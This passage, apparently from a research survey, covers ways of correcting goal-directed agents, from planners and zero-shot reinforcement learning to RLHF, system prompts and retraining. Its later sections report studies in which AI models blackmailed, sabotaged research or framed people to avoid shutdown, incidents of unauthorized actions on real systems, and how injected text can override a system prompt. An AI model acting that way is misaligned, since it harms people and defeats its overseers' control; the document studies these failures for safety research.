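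For the planner, the researchers reversed the sign of the cost. The original cost for a plan adds up the distances between the predicted latent states and the goal:

C = Σ ‖z_g − ẑ_t‖

With the sign reversed, the planner searches for the plan that maximizes this sum. HILP normally moves in the direction of the goal, so its direction was reversed.

The planner avoided the chaser more successfully than HILP across the range of chaser speeds. At a speed of 1.0, it also ended the episode farther from the chaser. This is probably because moving directly away from the chaser can lead an agent into a corner, which it can foresee only if it looks several steps ahead.

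This test omits the four goal-conditioned methods because their input can specify a place to reach but not a place to avoid. Repeatedly giving the policy a distant point as its goal could work around this, but the policy might pass close to the chaser on the way. Choosing safe points would require predicting the route, which is most of what a planner does.

A Gaussian target has the same limitation, because its probability is always highest at its centre. The reversed cost does correspond to a target distribution, because the rooms are limited in size. This distribution gives the lowest probability to the chaser's position and higher probabilities to places further away. Even the distribution-conditioned policies of Nasiriany and colleagues could not follow this target in their Gaussian form.

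Different inputs therefore allow different corrections:

| Correction | Goal state as input | Gaussian over goal states | Reward for each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to another place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move one object and ignore the rest | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stay away from a place | No | No | Yes |
| Divide time equally between two places | No | No | No |

Even a reward for each state cannot express the last correction, because if both places earn the same reward, an agent that stays in one does just as well as an agent that divides its time between them.

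### Rewards as inputs

Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to let an agent take the most general of these inputs, a reward function. Researchers first train the agent on data without rewards. They can then give it a reward function and get suitable behaviour without further training. *TD-JEPA* (2025) specifies that no planning is needed either.

Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, do this by predicting where a policy will spend its time. Suppose a robot has two options. If it turns left, it will spend 60% of its future time at a workbench, 10% at a charger and 30% elsewhere, with nearer times counting for more. If it turns right, the shares are 10%, 80% and 10%. The value of each option is the sum of these shares multiplied by the rewards:

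| Reward | Value of turning left | Value of turning right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the workbench | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 at the charger | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| −1 at the workbench | −0.6 | −0.1 |

People can change the reward without changing the predictions, and giving a place a negative reward makes the robot avoid it. The example is simplified, because the robot's later choices, and therefore the shares, also depend on the reward.

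A realistic environment has too many states for such a list. The method therefore learns two networks, F and B, whose outputs multiply to give the predicted visits. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, summarize how this leads to a policy. The network B compresses the reward function R into a short vector z = BR. The value of an action is then:

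Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)ᵀ z

The policy network receives z and the state and chooses the action with the highest value. If both networks were exact, this policy would be optimal for any bounded reward. In practice, z has a limited number of dimensions, so two different reward functions can have nearly the same vector.

To correct such an agent, people write a new reward function, apply it to a sample of stored states and compute a new z. No weights change, and nothing of the old reward remains in the input. If the reward for each state is ln T(s), the agent minimizes the preference term of the EFE. People could then change the target's location, width and form without retraining.

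HILP is a more limited method of the same kind. It learns a latent space in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction through that space. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes two ways to choose the direction. If the task is to reach a goal state, the direction is from the current state to the goal. For other rewards, linear regression gives the direction that best predicts the reward from the change in latent state.

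Because the policy only has to learn to move in each direction, it can combine what it learned in separate rooms, which may be why missing door crossings did not hurt its performance. But a single direction summarizes a complicated reward only crudely. *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (2024), which introduced HILP, leaves open whether movement along directions is enough. It also notes that a latent space with accurate distances may not exist when the environment is random or only partly visible.

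*TD-JEPA* combines zero-shot learning with JEPA's prediction of latent states. Its model predicts the long-run future under many policies, whereas the JEPA planners described earlier predict the result of particular actions. A later version, *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (October 2026), performed better than the original framework in all the domains tested, and better than other established zero-shot methods, including HILP and forward-backward representations, in most of them. The tests covered simulated mazes, object manipulation and body control.

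All these methods give each state a fixed reward and add the rewards up. An active inference agent that observes everything instead minimizes the KL divergence between its predicted outcomes and its target, which depends on how it distributes its visits. Bagatella and colleagues illustrate the problem with an environment that has one state and two actions. An agent that should try both actions equally often has to choose at random, but ordinary forward-backward training may produce only policies that always choose the same action.

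They therefore add an entropy bonus during training. The length of z then controls how random the policy is, so the precision is in effect part of the input too. The policy is completely random at a length of zero and becomes nearly deterministic as the length approaches 1.

When rewards cannot express an objective, their program samples many vectors z, predicts where each resulting policy would go and picks the best. In a simple test environment, it tried 1,024 vectors per objective. The chosen policies scored 0.90 for exploring as widely as possible, compared with 0.37 for ordinary forward-backward policies chosen in the same way. For an objective with a constraint, they scored 0.65 and the ordinary policies scored 0, although the 0.65 result varied greatly between the three runs.

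With a simulated walker, the objective was to match the behaviour of a partly random expert. The KL divergence from the expert's distribution over states and actions was 1.48 with the new policies and 9.40 with the ordinary ones. This task is close to the original aim of matching a target distribution, and the method needs no retraining when the target changes. But each new objective requires a search, which takes the method partway back towards planning, and the search is reliable only if the agent can accurately predict where its policies lead.

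### Policies that ignore or misread the goal

A policy that takes a goal as input may have learned to act on something other than that goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied a related failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went skilfully to the old place.

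*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better world model can make this kind of failure worse. If the part of the agent that represents the reward is wrong, more accurate predictions help the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

The coin agent had no separate goal input, but a goal-conditioned policy can fail in a similar way if the scene usually reveals the goal. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) explains why, for robots that receive their goals as written instructions. In the notation used here, with s for the scene, g for the goal and a for the action:

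I(a; g | s) ≤ H(g | s)

The left side measures how much the goal helps to predict the demonstrated action once the scene is known. The right side is the remaining uncertainty about the goal. Suppose that with a certain arrangement of objects on the table, the goal was "pick up the cup" in 95% of the demonstrations and "pick up the bowl" in the other 5%. The uncertainty is then about 0.20, so a policy that ignores its goal input can achieve a training loss within 0.20 of that of a policy that uses it perfectly. If the two goals were equally common, the difference could be as large as 0.69.

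*LangForce* (2026) trained one robot policy with instructions and another without them. Over 24 simulated household tasks, the first succeeded 47.8% of the time and the second 44.6%. A good score on these tasks is therefore poor evidence that a policy will follow a new instruction, though the result doesn't prove that the first policy ignored its instructions.

A better test keeps the scene the same and changes the goal. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026) studied policies that had learned to associate visual features with particular tasks. When the features and the instruction conflicted, the policies carried out the task that matched the features. If someone tried to correct such a robot, it would still act on the old preference even though the policy had received the new goal.

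In November, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) described a second failure that this test could miss. Researchers gave several robot policies a new request in a familiar scene. OpenVLA-OFT followed the scene instead of the request. π0 and π0.5 reacted to the request but moved to where the requested object had been during training. If the bowl was always on the left in the demonstrations and is now on the right, such a robot responds to "pick up the bowl" by reaching left.

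The researchers traced this failure in π0.5 by blocking different connections inside the network. The instruction can affect the action directly or through the parts of the image that show the named object. They found that the image pathway already guided the robot towards the object, but the direct pathway overrode it. They propose strengthening the image pathway and weakening the direct one. *When Listening Becomes Easier* instead changes the training to give language more influence on the policy without removing any information from the image.

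To check a correction, people should therefore freeze the weights, as in the devaluation test. They should then change the goal while keeping the scene the same, and separately move the objects while keeping the goal the same.

Hindsight relabelling should make these failures less likely, because it pairs similar states with many different goals, so the policy has to use its goal input to tell which one applies. But relabelling can only use goals that the recorded trajectories reached. In Sobal and colleagues' data without door crossings, the agent's current room always determined the goal's room, and relabelling could not produce a counterexample.

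## Language models steered by prompts

A chat model is also a policy network with a goal input. It reads all the text so far and outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The text usually starts with a system prompt, written by whoever deploys the model, and continues with the user's messages. Either can contain a goal, and words can express goals that a position or a Gaussian cannot, such as staying away from a place. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and may weigh consequences in it, but the same network writes that reasoning and nothing scores it against a separate target.

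### The target behind the training

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then often train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers y with a high reward r(y). A penalty keeps it close to the original model π₀:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

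Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the answer with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the penalty turns training into fitting a target distribution:

T(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r(y) and substituting the result into J, as with the loss of the goal-conditioned policy, gives:

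J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ T)

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. Since Z doesn't depend on π, the best policy is T. The KL divergence from T is the risk term of the EFE, with answers as the outcomes, and there is no information term. Korbak and colleagues make the connection to active inference themselves. But T mixes desire with expectation, as Ueltzhöffer's goal prior did, because it depends on both what people prefer and what the original model would have written.

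For example, suppose the original model gives a short answer 20% of the time and a long one 80% of the time. The reward is 2 for the short answer and 0 for the long one, and β is 1. The short answer's weight is 0.2 × e², or about 1.48, and the long answer's is 0.8. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a probability of 65% for the short answer and 35% for the long one. If β were 0.5, the short answer's probability would be 93%.

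An answer that the original model rarely gives needs a much larger reward to become likely. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) is exact when there are only two answers. In that case, raising the short answer's probability from 20% to 99% requires its reward to exceed the other's by about 6β. If the original model gave the short answer only once in 1,000 times, reaching 99% would require a difference of 11.5β.

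During training, the reward model and a copy of the original model together define the target, which people can edit by changing the reward. After training, the language model answers without either of them. Its preference for short answers is then in its weights, as in Millidge's policy network.

Anyone with the original model can still recover part of the target by computing β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) for each answer. In the example, this gives 1.18 for the short answer and −0.82 for the long one, which preserves the original 2-point difference. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes two methods that build on such comparisons. Emulated fine-tuning uses the difference between a trained model and its original as a reward for steering a third model. Decoding-time realignment imitates training with a different β, which can strengthen or weaken a learned preference without retraining.

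### Reversing the reward

Now people decide that long answers were better all along, and they give the 2 points to the long answer instead. If they retrain the model, the result depends on which model they use as π₀ in the new penalty:

| Model | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 80% |
| Trained to favour short answers | 65% | 35% |
| Retrained to favour long answers, penalty relative to the trained model | 20% | 80% |
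| Retrained to favour long answers, penalty relative to the original | 3% | 97% |

In the third row, the new reward only cancels the old one. To remove the old preference completely, people need either the original model as the reference or a reward large enough to outweigh what the first training added. The figures also depend on the network fitting its target perfectly.

Korbak and colleagues stress that the choice of target is separate from the method used to approximate it. One method is to train the model, and another is to keep its weights fixed and score its answers as it writes them. People can also write "give long answers" in the prompt, without using a formula.

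### How far prompts move behaviour

Changing the prompt is the quickest way to correct a language model's behavior. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that people can edit a system prompt instantly, while retraining takes much longer. It adds that developers rarely report systematic tests of how well their system prompts work.

Prompts can have large effects. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) gave models one system prompt favouring individual rights and another favouring government authority, and measured how strongly they endorsed limits on rights under each. In English, the average endorsement scores under the two prompts differed by 3.10 points, where a difference near 4 means a model is extremely easy to steer. A model's score without steering did not predict how much the prompts would change it. Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest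 score without steering but shifted the most.

Prompts tend to shift each model from its own starting point instead of moving every model to the same place. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated moral dilemmas and could change their verdicts. A prompt to emphasize empathy made every model appeal to that value 20–40% more. Another prompt told the models to value consensus as much as correctness. All of them then changed their verdicts more often, but GPT still did so much less often than Claude and Gemini, and the models did not agree with each other more often.

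Complicated preferences are harder to convey. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and ranked the values by how often each one won. They derived a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They then put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt and repeated the dilemmas. If the models had used the ranking as a planner uses its target, the two rankings should have moved closer together. They moved slightly closer for a few small models but further apart for many others, and consistently further apart for Claude models.

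Part of the problem may be that some of the rankings in the prompts described the models' values poorly. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference", they did so in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, and Mahajan and colleagues ignored those answers. However, the result fits an earlier study they cite, by Liu and colleagues, in which system prompts improved alignment by about 23% for a set of three values but only about 4% for a set of six.

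*VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested finer control, with prompts that asked for one of four levels, from strongly rejecting a value to strongly holding it. Across 500 test questions, the models fell into three groups by how much they responded. The same prompt can therefore correct one model much more strongly than another.

Training can also leave a model with a disposition that prompts don't easily override. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that training models to be helpful and harmless makes them good at playing a polite, educated assistant and poor at playing anyone else. It finds that "the prior often wins" when a user wants something that conflicts with this role. The paper proposes controlling the strength of a system prompt with contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of predictions for the next token and exaggerates the difference.

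### Prompts as evidence

These results show a limit of the analogy between a prompt and a planner's target. When people replace the Mountain Car agent's target, the planner's formula determines how each score changes. A prompt, which has no fixed place in a formula, works more like evidence about what to write next, because the network has learned from training what usually follows text of that kind.

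Suppose a model's weights favour long answers by 4 to 1, and a system prompt asking for short answers multiplies the odds of a short answer by 20. The odds are then 5 to 1, and the model gives a short answer 83% of the time. Next, a user pastes in a document that contains the sentence "always answer at length", and this divides the odds by 10. The probability of a short answer drops to 33%, although nobody has changed the system prompt. (Real networks don't combine instructions this neatly, but the example shows how the weights, the prompt and other text can all compete.)

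Anyone who can add text to the input can therefore influence the goal, including anyone who writes a web page or email that the model reads. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. A planner with a separate target is better protected. Fujii and Murata's robot arm, for example, receives its goal image separately from its camera images, so holding a picture up to the camera would not change its goal.

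Defenders of prompts can reply that training makes some inputs binding. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) traces this idea to Wallace and colleagues, who proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions. Typically, the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text from tools such as web search. Developers train models to follow the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. Some methods mark each part of the input with its source, while others train the model to ignore instructions inside documents. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides training data for teaching frontier models the hierarchy. In the example, training might reduce the effect of the pasted sentence from a factor of 10 to 1.5, and the model would then give a short answer 77% of the time.

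The experiments give this reply some support. In the moral debates, every model changed its behaviour in response to the system prompt, so these models treat it as an instruction to some degree. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that a model can still give too much weight to a user's request that conflicts with the system prompt. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn a fixed set of fewer than five ranks for instructions, and it is unclear whether they can handle more. An agent that takes instructions from many people and programs may need more.

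The hierarchy is a learned disposition, stored in the same weights as the model's other preferences. It makes prompts more reliable, but it doesn't turn them into parameters. Developers also wouldn't want every system prompt to be binding, because some people write harmful ones. For people to safely correct a model through its prompt, the model has to distinguish legitimate corrections from harmful instructions, and it can rely only on its training to do so.

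### Scoring answers as the model writes

A reward that people apply at run time is closer to a planner's target, because it stays outside the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two forms. In one, the model writes several complete answers, and the program returns the one with the highest reward. The other form adjusts the model's choice of each token y_t:

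score(y_t) = ln π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) + w r(x, y_1 … y_t)

Here x is the prompt, π is the frozen model and w is the weight on the reward. A softmax over the scores gives the new probabilities. Since r has to evaluate an unfinished answer, it works best if it can predict how the answer will turn out, much as a value network does.

People correct the model by replacing r, and the new reward takes effect at the next token. The weights don't change, so the model keeps its old preference. In the two-answer example, suppose people apply the reversed reward to the model trained for short answers, scoring whole answers. The probability of a long answer rises to 80% when w is 1 and to 97% when w is 2. People therefore have to choose a w large enough to outweigh the old preference.

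Some corrections need only a simple rule. Korbak and colleagues note that, to prevent swearing, a program can discard any answer that contains a swear word and ask the model for another. This takes an average of 1.25 attempts if the model swears in one answer out of five, and 100 if it swears in 99 out of 100.

More complicated preferences require a learned reward model, so part of the preference is again in a network's weights, as in the reward-seeking planner of Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues. Retraining the reward model requires new human comparisons, which are noisy. In two well-known projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Reward models also have weaknesses that a language model can exploit, and they read the same text as the language model, so keeping the reward separate does not fully protect it from manipulation.

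Methods that sample several answers and pick the one with the best score are limited to the answers the model writes, just as the robots that choose among proposed actions are limited to those proposals. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation. The paper instead uses the gradient of the reward model to insert a few tokens that steer the model towards better answers.

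Run-time scoring also slows every answer. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt for ARGS, a method that scores each token. Adjusting the reward during decoding added only about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token answer, so most of the time goes into applying the reward rather than adjusting it, whatever the reward favours.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) directly compares normal answer times with those of a related method, which mixes the predictions of two models instead of using a reward. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method increased the time per answer from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. Across the models tested, the standard setting was 4.6 to 6.6 times slower than normal. A faster setting took about twice the normal time and kept roughly 80% of the safety benefit.

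*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) describes a method in which a small model drafts candidate text and a reward model is used to select from it. The method approximates the same kind of target as KL-penalized training and cuts the total delay by up to 28%. The remaining delay may be acceptable for a correction that people need for only a few days, but if the correction applies to every future answer, retraining avoids repeating the delay each time.

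### What retraining reaches

Retraining changes the model's disposition, so the correction no longer depends on a prompt or a scorer. But retraining requires examples, and the model may learn to behave well only in situations like them.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tested models in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could pursue a goal from its system prompt by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that being shut down would prevent them from achieving the goal. This is the incentive Hudson warns about, and here it came from a goal written into the prompt.

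The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the tests. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for instance to act openly and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instruction before training. The new answers explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. This method moves the effect of a prompt into the weights, much as a habit network learns to reproduce a planner's choices.

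With nearly three times as much of this data, about 85 million tokens, the rate fell to about 1%. However, direct training on such dilemmas largely taught the model to handle one kind of situation, and did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

A different dataset generalized better. In it, a user asks the model for advice about an ethical dilemma, so the model has nothing to gain. Only 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of the 85 million, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

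They also trained models on documents about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model originally misbehaved because its earlier safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations it fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which supports this explanation.

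The target formula leads to the same expectation. If the reward is equal for all answers to some prompt, exp(r/β) cancels against Z, and T(y) equals π₀(y). Training then doesn't favor any departure from the original model on that prompt. People can shape the answers to such prompts by adding cases to the reward or by changing the original model, as the documents and stories did.

Retraining can therefore change behavior well beyond the trained cases, but good results on those cases don't prove that it has. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the broader training. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their own tests also cover a limited set of situations. They found that models gave different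 answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

Finding an effective retraining method now takes less human work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) reported that Claude, working on its own, trained models to do better on benchmarks for all ten kinds of alignment failure it worked on, without reducing their other abilities. But better scores on these benchmarks don't show how the models behave in other situations.

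Problems have also persisted through several rounds of training. Three days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed incidents in which Claude models had taken unauthorized actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, and it partly blamed its own operational security. It also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, both of which it had already described in the documentation of earlier models.

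In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's overall judgement rather than the result of a single experiment, but it is more recent than the work of Kutasov and colleagues and draws on experience with stronger models. The two are compatible, since some training methods can generalize much better than others even if broad changes are still hard to achieve.

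Someone who retrains a model therefore knows only how it behaves in the situations they have tested. Tests modelled on outcome devaluation should include situations that look nothing like the training examples. Even these tests may not be enough if a model behaves well for the wrong reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about why it acts. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to monitor the network's internal activations.
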